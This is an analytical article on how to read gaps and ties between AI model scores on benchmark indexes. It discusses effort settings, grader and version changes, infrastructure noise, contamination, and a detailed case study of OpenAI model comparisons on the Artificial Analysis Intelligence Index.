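Picking a version's best effort setting could bias its index score upward by as much as the reported gaps between versions. If a version has five equally good effort settings whose success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.9 index points too high on average. The highest effort setting is often the best by a clear margin, which makes this bias smaller.

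The simplest remedy is to name the setting before the test, for example by always comparing max with max. A tester can also use a first run to choose the setting, then run it again for the published score. In the example, the second run would reduce the bias from 0.9 to about 0.3 points. Only a separate set of tasks would remove the remaining bias, because the chosen setting may suit these particular tasks.

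### Bayesian answers and the case against significance tests

A significance test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equal. A buyer usually wants to know how likely the new version is to be better, and by how much. Bayesian methods estimate both directly by combining the data with a prior, which describes what the buyer believed before the test.

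Suppose two versions tie exactly, again with a standard error of 1.06. If the buyer had no expectation either way, there is a 50% chance that the new version is better and a 65% chance that the two are within 1 point of each other. If past releases instead led the buyer to expect an improvement of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the tie lowers the expected improvement to 0.4 points, but there is still a 68% chance that the new version is better.

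One common misreading of confidence intervals, according to *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, is that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A Bayesian interval does have this meaning, but only for someone who accepts the prior. That is a weakness when the two sides of an argument have different interests, since a developer could defend almost any tie with an optimistic prior. Lakens sees Bayesian methods and significance tests as complementary, because the first express belief and the second limit how often people make false claims.

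Critics also object that significance tests address a hypothesis nobody believes, that two different models have exactly the same true score. With enough data, any difference becomes significant. In Wang's example, two models have success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. Enough repeats would show that they differ, but not that the difference matters. The objection is correct, and is a good reason to report the size of a gap with its interval and judge it against a margin.

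Error control is still useful because developers release new versions every few weeks, and someone who announced every one-point lead as progress would often be reporting noise. Tomek and colleagues similarly hold that fixed thresholds suit formal decisions but are often unnecessary in exploratory work.

How much evidence a buyer needs depends on the difference in price. If two versions cost the same and switching is free, the buyer can reasonably pick the one with the higher score, even if it leads by only half a point, because a wrong choice would do little harm. If the new version costs two and a half times as much, a half-point lead with a range of ±2.1 points is a poor reason to pay for it.

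## What moves a score when the model has not changed

Repeats, extra tasks and paired comparisons reduce random error, but they do nothing about a systematic shift, such as a stricter grader or a shorter time limit. If T is a version's true score under agreed conditions and b is the shift that the actual conditions add, then

observed gap = (T_A − T_B) + (b_A − b_B) + random error

More testing shrinks only the last term. A shift of the same size for both versions cancels out of the gap between their scores, but one that affects A more than B stays in the gap and looks just like a difference in ability.

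The shift seems to have left the gap between models unchanged in the Coding Agent Index, a separate index that tests models inside coding tools. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 59 points for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 62 for Claude Opus 5.5. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported 55 for Carbon and 58 for Opus. Both had lost four points, presumably because the company had changed the index, and the gap was still three. Comparing scores across the two dates gives a wrong answer, though. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 59 in November, which equals Carbon's October score but is about three points above Carbon's score on the same day.

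### New graders

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index on 6 August 2026. In this version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the three different models that had graded AA-Omniscience, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis chose it for its strong agreement with human judgement. The release also updated 𝜏³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, and corrected its grading of agents that had recovered from a problem.

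Rankings stayed largely the same, and Claude Opus 5 kept first place with 63 points. Most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7. It gained 2.2 points on a model that rose by 0.5, though neither model had changed. That is slightly more than the 2.1-point range estimated earlier for a paired comparison of two versions. More than one component probably contributed, because AA-Omniscience had a weight of 12% at the time, and Muse Spark's score on it would have had to rise by more than 22 percentage points to produce the whole increase.

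A better grader can still favour some models. GPT-5.6 Luna and its successor GPT-6 Luna now do some or all of the grading on four components, which together have 45% of the weight. If they grade answers from other OpenAI models more leniently, this will distort a comparison between an OpenAI model and a Google model but barely affect one between two OpenAI versions. Leniency can change scores less when the grader only checks a short answer against a key, as in HLE-Diamond, than when it applies a rubric, as in FrontierCode.

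Different testers may also use different inputs and graders for the same tasks. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sends each model the original PDF and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Did regrading give Claude Opus 5.5 its extra point?

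Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index came out on 27 October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed it at 59 on 17 November. In between, the index had moved to version 5.0.1. The only change in the version history is to CritPt, the physics component. The CritPt team had made its grading more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model.

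The regrade is the likely cause. Gemini 4 Carbon also gained a point over the same period, while GPT-6 Astra stayed at 57. One more CritPt problem marked correct in all five repeats adds 0.25 index points. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 61%, so there were many failed attempts that a better grader could mark correct. A single problem could have been enough to raise the rounded index score by a point, for example by moving the total from 58.3 to 58.55. Artificial Analysis did not publish CritPt scores from before and after the regrade side by side, so this is an inference.

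Because of rounding, GPT-6 Astra could also have gained as much as Claude Opus 5.5 without its published score changing, for example by rising from 57.1 to 57.35. The published lead of Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra doubled from one point to two, but the true lead may not have changed.

Replacing whole components moves scores much further. Version 5.0 took over from the 4.3 series, which was in use in late September and October.

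| Model | 4.3 series | Version 5.0 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | – |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported the tie at 53 on 30 September, and four weeks later the same two models were seven points apart. The scales of the two versions are not interchangeable, even though Claude Opus 5.5 happened to score 58 on both, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from five points to one. Earlier changes were larger. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which used version 4.3.2.

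### Effort settings

The effort setting can matter more than any of these revisions. On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on max, with the cost per task rising from $0.98 to $10.04. Opus 5.5 led the index, but at low effort it scored a point below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at max. The effect also depends on the index version. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points from low to max effort on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5.0.

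A fair comparison of two versions therefore has to hold something fixed, and the obvious choice is the name of the setting. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon tied at 60 when both ran at high effort. But Neon also has a higher setting, xhigh, on which it scored 61, so comparing the two at their best settings gives Neon a one-point lead. Comparing them at the same setting suits a user who will leave the setting alone after an upgrade, while comparing them at their best settings suits someone who wants the best results available.

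A buyer would rather compare models at the same cost. At standard prices, Neon on xhigh cost $6.44 per task and Carbon $7.76, so Neon scored higher and cost less. But Google launched Carbon at a 50% discount, which would bring its cost to about $3.88 per task. At that price, Neon costs two-thirds more per task for one extra point. Neon at high effort would still match Carbon's score for slightly less money.

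Fixing the number of tokens gives a different result because it removes any advantage from writing more. Neon on xhigh used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon, so some of its one-point lead may come from longer reasoning.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied in September, but Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. With the same token limit for both, GPT-6 Astra would probably have been ahead. Argon cost less per task at its discounted price, $1.99 against $3.26, but would cost more at its full price of $3.98. A price change can therefore reverse a comparison by cost even when neither model has changed.

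The highest effort setting doesn't get the best score on every component, either. On GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh. Under the assumptions behind the index's error bar, that drop is about 2.6 times the standard error from run-to-run noise, which would normally be good evidence of a real effect on these tasks. But if the drop was picked out after looking at all nine components, Holm's method requires a p-value below 0.0056. The p-value here is about 0.009, so the drop may be due to chance.

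*More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a model's capability as a curve that rises with its token budget. AISI found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite required at least ten million tokens to solve. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can't check its answers there as it can check a program by running it.

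Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so a small budget can hide progress between versions. AISI measured this with a time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Among models released over the past year, the estimated trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Two versions could tie at the smaller budget because both run out of tokens on the hard tasks that would separate them.

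*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. This gives a fuller answer than any single pair of scores, but it multiplies the cost of testing. Scores at several effort settings are a cheaper approximation. If the new version is ahead at every cost, the choice of budget doesn't matter. If it is ahead at only some, neither version is better overall, and the buyer has to know how much they will spend per task.

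### Memory, harnesses and time limits

When a model works as an agent, its score depends partly on the computer it works on. Anthropic's 2026 study *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. Up to 6% of tasks were failing this way, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

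Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from strict limits to none, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. With strict limits, infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of tasks. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by a further 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost four points. The extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. The score without limits was six points higher than with strict ones (p < 0.01).

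Memory limits on the test machine can favour one version over another. On a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing many software libraries. If the machine has little memory, the installation crashes before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with either little or ample memory. If a new version differs from its predecessor only in installing libraries first, it will do worse only on the machine with little memory.

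The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below three percentage points unless the set-ups are documented and match, which is sensible for scores from different testers. In the Intelligence Index, the two terminal components together have a weight of 25%, so a six-point shift on both would move the total by 1.5 points. Most of that shift would cancel if both versions ran on the same system, though it may not cancel completely if they were tested months apart. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect.

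The harness can affect a score even more than the machine. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model the same but replaced OpenAI's own harness, Codex, with Terminus 2. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model had mostly been running out of time. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* accordingly lists results for each combination of model and harness.

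Buchanan and colleagues also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The paper describes the ranking as stable, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between old and new. That is stable enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but many close pairs could have changed order. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list would have given a higher correlation, 0.984, so the actual ranking changed more than that.

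The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, the version the index uses. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran into limits on time and output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis keeps the benchmark's time limits and resources, but uses the mini-swe-agent harness and stops the agent after 500 steps. Its scores are therefore comparable with each other, but not necessarily with those a developer gets from its own harness.

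### Frozen Elo ratings

AA-Briefcase can bias a comparison even if the test has not changed. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating in the index, so a model that was lucky in its early matches permanently keeps an inflated rating. This turns an error that would otherwise have faded into a systematic one.

Carbon was rated 1609 in October and Neon 1700 in November. This difference alone adds 0.68 points to Neon's total, most of its published one-point lead. If refitting the two ratings together would raise Carbon's by 50 points, freezing them has added almost 0.4 points to that lead.

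If the ratings were not frozen, every total would change whenever a new model joined, making old scores even harder to use. Artificial Analysis could instead refit all the ratings at each new index version. It updated the frozen ratings of another component during version 4.0, after making the test more robust to rare software failures.

### Public tasks in training data

Developers train language models on internet text, so the tasks and solutions of a public benchmark can end up in the training data. A model that has memorised a solution will produce it in every repeat. Contamination tends to look like progress between successive versions, because the newer one usually has more recent training data and has had more chance to see the answers.

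Since version 5.0, benchmarks with private tasks or held-out answers have made up 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis also removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. A FrontierCode attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution, and agents working on AA-Briefcase have no internet access. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

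The other 40% of the weight is still exposed to contamination. If contamination raised a new version's score by five percentage points on each of those components, its index score would rise by two points. Readers can check for this by splitting the gap between two versions into a private and a public part. A version that leads on both is probably better. A lead that comes only from the public part is suspicious, but it could be genuine, since that part includes most of the command-line work and all the expert-level questions.

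Private tasks also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors, and a tester who reaches a model over the internet has to send the tasks to the company that runs it.

### What must match before comparing two scores

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old results are still usable. A change in the first number means that testers must run the models again, a change in the second that they must regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third that they can keep the old scores. The Intelligence Index does not follow this scheme, and its move from 5.0 to 5.0.1 involved regrading every model on CritPt. It went through seven versions between August and November 2026, so even scores published a few weeks apart may not be comparable. Before comparing two, a reader should check that they share:

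- the index version, down to the last digit
- the tester and the graders
- the effort setting, or else the cost or number of tokens per task, with prices from the same date
- the harness and its limits on steps, time and memory
- the set of matches behind any Elo rating, or a gap too large for a new fit to close

No one can match two versions' exposure to public tasks, so a lead should also appear on the private components.

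## What the tie between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index on 3 September 2026. Version 4.2 came out the next day and put GPT-6 Astra four points ahead. On version 4.3, later that month, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47. The gap was still about six points on 29 September, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) placed a newer OpenAI model five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below GPT-6 Astra.

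In the original tie, the two models' scores were close even before rounding. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the version 4.1.1 scores as 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Taking the tie apart

On launch day, Artificial Analysis described how GPT-6 Astra's component scores differed from its predecessor's. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by four percentage points on the same test and by six on Humanity's Last Exam. But GPT-6 Astra lost about 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work from 44 occupations that Artificial Analysis adapted from an OpenAI dataset. It also lost two to three points each on 𝜏³-Banking, AA-LCR and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

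The table shows these changes in index points, calculated with the weights that Artificial Analysis set in June. The last column shows each change divided by its standard error.

| Component | Weight | Change | Index points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | +41 | +1.64 | about 40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | +6 | +0.72 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | +4 | +0.32 | 6 |
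| GPQA Diamond | 6% | +1.4 | +0.08 | 0.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | −80 Elo | −0.80 | 3.4 |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | −2 to −3 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| SciCode | 8% | −2 to −3 | −0.20 | 0.7 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | −2 to −3 | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and CritPt | 22% | (remainder) | −0.96 | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+0.30** | |

The GPQA Diamond figure comes from OpenAI's own tests. The GDPval-AA row assumes the same conversion from Elo to index points as the AA-Briefcase row. Artificial Analysis did not describe changes in Terminal-Bench 2.1 or CritPt, so their row is the remainder needed to reach the total. If the CritPt score did not change, GPT-6 Astra must have scored about six percentage points (1.5 standard errors) lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

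The standard errors are for a paired comparison, with an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the two models' success rates. AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions at the time, Humanity's Last Exam had 2,158 and GDPval-AA had 220 tasks. 𝜏³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR were given an assumed 100 tasks each, with three repeats. A test with three repeats would need at least about 570 tasks for a fall of three percentage points to be significant.

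The three big gains and the loss on GDPval-AA are therefore clearly larger than their own noise. Together, these four changes put GPT-6 Astra 1.9 index points ahead, with a 95% range of about 0.6 points either way, which is a real improvement. The remaining components have more than half of the weight but far fewer tasks. On those, GPT-6 Astra was 1.6 points behind, with a range of about 1.8, so the decline could be chance.

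Cancellation fits best of the three readings of a tie, because there were large gains and a large loss that was not noise. But the loss on GDPval-AA offset less than a third of the gains, and most of the remaining offset came from small falls on small tests. The coarseness of the index therefore probably helped to produce the tie. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for version 4.1.1 as a whole runs from GPT-6 Astra being about 1.6 points worse to its being about 2.2 points better.

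Equal ability is the least plausible explanation for the tie. Of the questions each model failed to get right, one answered 92% wrongly and the other 51%, a large difference in behavior that a user would notice.

GPT-6 Astra's largest gain came from guessing less often, and how far that counts as intelligence is debatable. If its hallucination rate had stayed at 92%, it would have scored 1.3 points below its predecessor. The model also answered more questions correctly, so it did not give up correct answers by guessing less.

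GPT-6 Astra's loss on GDPval-AA may partly reflect weaker presentation. On AA-Briefcase, which was not yet in the index, it gained about 80 Elo points overall. Its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation. The GDPval-AA judges also compare finished files side by side, so GPT-6 Astra could have lost some matches there because its documents looked plainer.

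### How the tie became four points

Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase with a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf with a weight of 10%, removed GPQA Diamond, and changed the weight of every remaining test. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and by 33.2% to 28.2% on GDP.pdf. The table shows estimates of how much each change added to GPT-6 Astra's lead, using the launch-day differences for the older tests.

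| Change in version 4.2 | Effect on the lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase enters at 15% | +0.64 |
| GDP.pdf enters at 10% | +0.50 |
| Non-hallucination rises from 4% to 5% | +0.41 |
| GDPval-AA falls from 20% to 10% | +0.40 |
| 𝜏³-Banking falls from 14% to 5% | +0.23 |
| GPQA Diamond leaves | −0.08 |
| Small changes to Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience accuracy, SciCode and AA-LCR | −0.07 |
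| **Total** | **+2.03** |

The new tests contributed about 1.1 points and the new weights about 0.9. Halving the weight of GDPval-AA, the one test on which GPT-6 Astra had clearly done worse, helped that model almost as much as adding GDP.pdf. Dropping GPQA Diamond made hardly any difference, because both models scored around 95% on it.

These effects would raise the lead from 0.3 to 2.3 points, which leaves up to 1.7 points of the published four-point lead unexplained. Rounding could account for almost a point of that. The weight of Terminal-Bench 2.1 also fell from 16% to 10%, which would have helped GPT-6 Astra if it had done worse on that test. The weight of CritPt rose from 6% to 10%.

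The rest probably came from changes in grading. Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the AA-LCR answer keys and improved the way it samples matches for the two Elo ratings. It also raised the SciCode time limit from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had been counting as failures. Any of these changes could have shifted one model's score more than the other's.

Neither new test is strong evidence by itself. GPT-6 Astra's lead of five percentage points on the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf is about 1.7 standard errors. Its lead on AA-Briefcase is about 2.3 standard errors if the 91 tasks are independent, and about 1.8 if tasks from the same scenario are as closely related as software tasks from one repository. But both results favour GPT-6 Astra, and combining them gives a z-score of about 2.5 even with the lower AA-Briefcase figure. GPT-6 Astra was therefore likely better at this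 kind of work.

The same happened on a larger scale with version 4.3, which replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 𝜏³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%. That difference of 19.2 percentage points is more than four standard errors and adds 1.9 points to the index gap, enough to explain its rise from four points to six. Harder tasks are one likely reason why Terminal-Bench 4.0 separated the models so much better than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis also switched to a different harness, and the benchmark's designers had revised its time limits, so these changes may also have contributed.

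### Was the revision fair?

Artificial Analysis changed its index the day after the tie, which looks suspicious. The company said it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that frontier models were now advancing so quickly that the index needed an immediate interim update. Version 4.2 also doubled the weight of private test sets, from 20% to 40%. When the company released version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

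The reasons are plausible. AA-Briefcase had been public since June, and a test on which leading models score 95% was due for removal. But the company already knew some of GPT-6 Astra's results when it chose the new weights. Its launch-day article reported the model's gain on AA-Briefcase and its loss on GDPval-AA, and the next day the company added AA-Briefcase to the index and halved the weight of GDPval-AA.

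The revisions did not favour OpenAI's models in general. GPT-5.6 Sol was about two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on version 4.1.1 and four behind on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra went from 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to level with it. The new tests helped one OpenAI model and hurt another, as one would expect if they measured something GPT-6 Astra did better. Publishing both versions' scores side by side for a few weeks would have made this easier for readers to check.

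Some readers had already complained about the old version. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch-day discussion on Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that GPT-6 Astra, Grok and Meta's Muse all had 61 points, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at 60. The commenter thought this looked like an "artificial ceiling" on everyone except Anthropic.

A deliberate cap is very unlikely, but the scores did bunch together, and later versions of the index removed much of the bunching. GLM-5.3 was one point behind GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 and 25 points behind on version 5. The old index evidently contained too few tasks that only the strongest models could do. Readers who took the scores at face value would have thought that half a dozen companies had reached the same level.

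The revisions also changed what a buyer would conclude from the index. On version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same score. On version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-6 Astra scored 46 at low effort for $0.82 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to be run at max effort, for $1.99 per task, to score 47. The two models were closest at max effort, where GPT-6 Astra led by six points. Its lead was nine points at each of the next two settings down, 11 at medium and 12 at low.

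### OpenAI's launch claims

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a much bigger step than the index suggested. In Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" that people might eventually see as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The launch page described it as the world's most intelligent model. The same page included Intelligence Index scores showing Astra nearly tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, and both behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7.

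Most of the page's other results favoured GPT-6 Astra, and some by a wide margin:

| Benchmark, as OpenAI reported it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
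| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the model also appeared to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of these self-reported benchmarks. A developer can choose which benchmarks to show, and OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The article called this odd because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of such work. GPT-6 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. This doesn't prove that OpenAI omitted the benchmark for that reason, but it shows how selective reporting can hide a worse result.

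Artificial Analysis's own tests support the large gains, however. The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 19 percentage points, close to the 21 in OpenAI's table. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6% of AutomationBench workflows, almost the same as OpenAI's 41.4%, although Artificial Analysis used a private set of tasks.

On 3 September, the index included none of the first three benchmarks in the table. Version 5 includes all three, and OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench-Science alone would put GPT-6 Astra 6.3 points ahead in that version. The tie therefore depended on which tests the index included as well as on how their results cancelled out.

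"Generational leap" fairly describes the change on long command-line tasks, where the success rate rose by half on one benchmark and almost tripled on another. The phrase fits poorly for web research and GPQA Diamond, where there was little room left to improve, and for the professional tasks in GDPval-AA, where GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Coding Agent Index

On the Coding Agent Index, which tests OpenAI's models in Codex, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.0 in September and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.1, at about the same cost per task. Artificial Analysis called this "significant gains" in its headline, but said the two models performed similarly on the Intelligence Index.

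A lead of 1.9 points is weak evidence of better coding. The error bar derived for the Intelligence Index does not apply to this index, which has different components, but later results give some idea of how much scores can vary. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.1 Sol, the model scored three points higher at xhigh, its second-highest effort setting, than at max. That difference may have been chance, or the model may have done worse when it reasoned for longer, but either way it was larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

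The change in token use is much more convincing. GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a slightly higher score, which roughly offset a 2.5-fold rise in the price per token. On the Intelligence Index, the new model used only about 10% fewer output tokens, so it cost much more there. A developer using Codex had a reasonable case for upgrading in September, based more on efficiency than on the two extra points.

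### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next releases produced several more gaps and ties. The table compares each gap with ±2.1 points, the range for a paired comparison on version 5, which is approximate for the earlier versions.

| Comparison | Index version | Gap on the Intelligence Index | Outside ±2.1? | Gap on the Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1.1 | 0.3 | No | 2 |
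| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 4 | Yes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | 6 | Yes | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol over GPT-6 Sol | 4.3.2 | 4 | Yes | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol over GPT-6 Astra | 4.3.2 | −1 | No | −2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra | 5.0.1 | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol over GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.0.1 | 2 | No | −3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol over GPT-6 Astra | 5.0.1 | 0 | No | about −5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was a broad improvement over GPT-6 Sol, which it replaced after seven days. Every component change that Artificial Analysis described was a gain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by 12 percentage points, accuracy on AA-Omniscience by eight, GDP.pdf by six and Humanity's Last Exam by five, and the hallucination rate fell by six. The two Elo-based components rose by four and five points after conversion. With the weights of version 4.3, these changes add up to 4.5 index points, close to the published gain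 of four. GPT-6 Sol had scored only one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference well within the noise, but it cost half as much.

Artificial Analysis described GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" because it scored one point lower than GPT-6 Astra at under a quarter of the cost. A one-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the index did not show which model was better. The uncertainty hardly mattered to buyers, since the cheaper model was at worst a few points behind.

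The November releases reversed the pattern of September. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but level with it on the Coding Agent Index. Rounding could have inflated the five-point gap by almost a point, but the gap would still exceed the unpaired range of 3.3 points, so the improvement on the Intelligence Index was real. GPT-6.2 Astra did particularly well in science and factual knowledge, leading all models on Terminal-Bench-Science and coming second to Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience accuracy. Those four tests carry half the weight in version 5, and a coding tool may make little use of what they measure.

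The tie on the Coding Agent Index is harder to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have been no better at coding, or its gains and losses may have cancelled out as they had in September. Results for the smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, are a reason to check the component scores first. It lost three points on the index, mostly because its score fell 14 points on one question-answering test, where it was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to leave out key facts. A company that uses the model to explain code would probably notice that weakness, but one that uses it to edit code might not.

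GPT-6.2 Sol also tied with GPT-6 Astra at 57 on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis called the two "on par". If that means equal ability, it goes beyond the evidence, because the true difference could be two points or more in either direction. But GPT-6.2 Sol cost only about 15% as much per task and is unlikely to be more than about three points behind on this index. The tie was therefore a good argument for the new model, unlike in September, when the new model was the expensive one.

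The tie in November doesn't extend to coding tools. On the Coding Agent Index at max effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol later scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. The index was revised between those two comparisons. If the revision left the gaps unchanged, GPT-6.2 Sol was about five points behind GPT-6 Astra.
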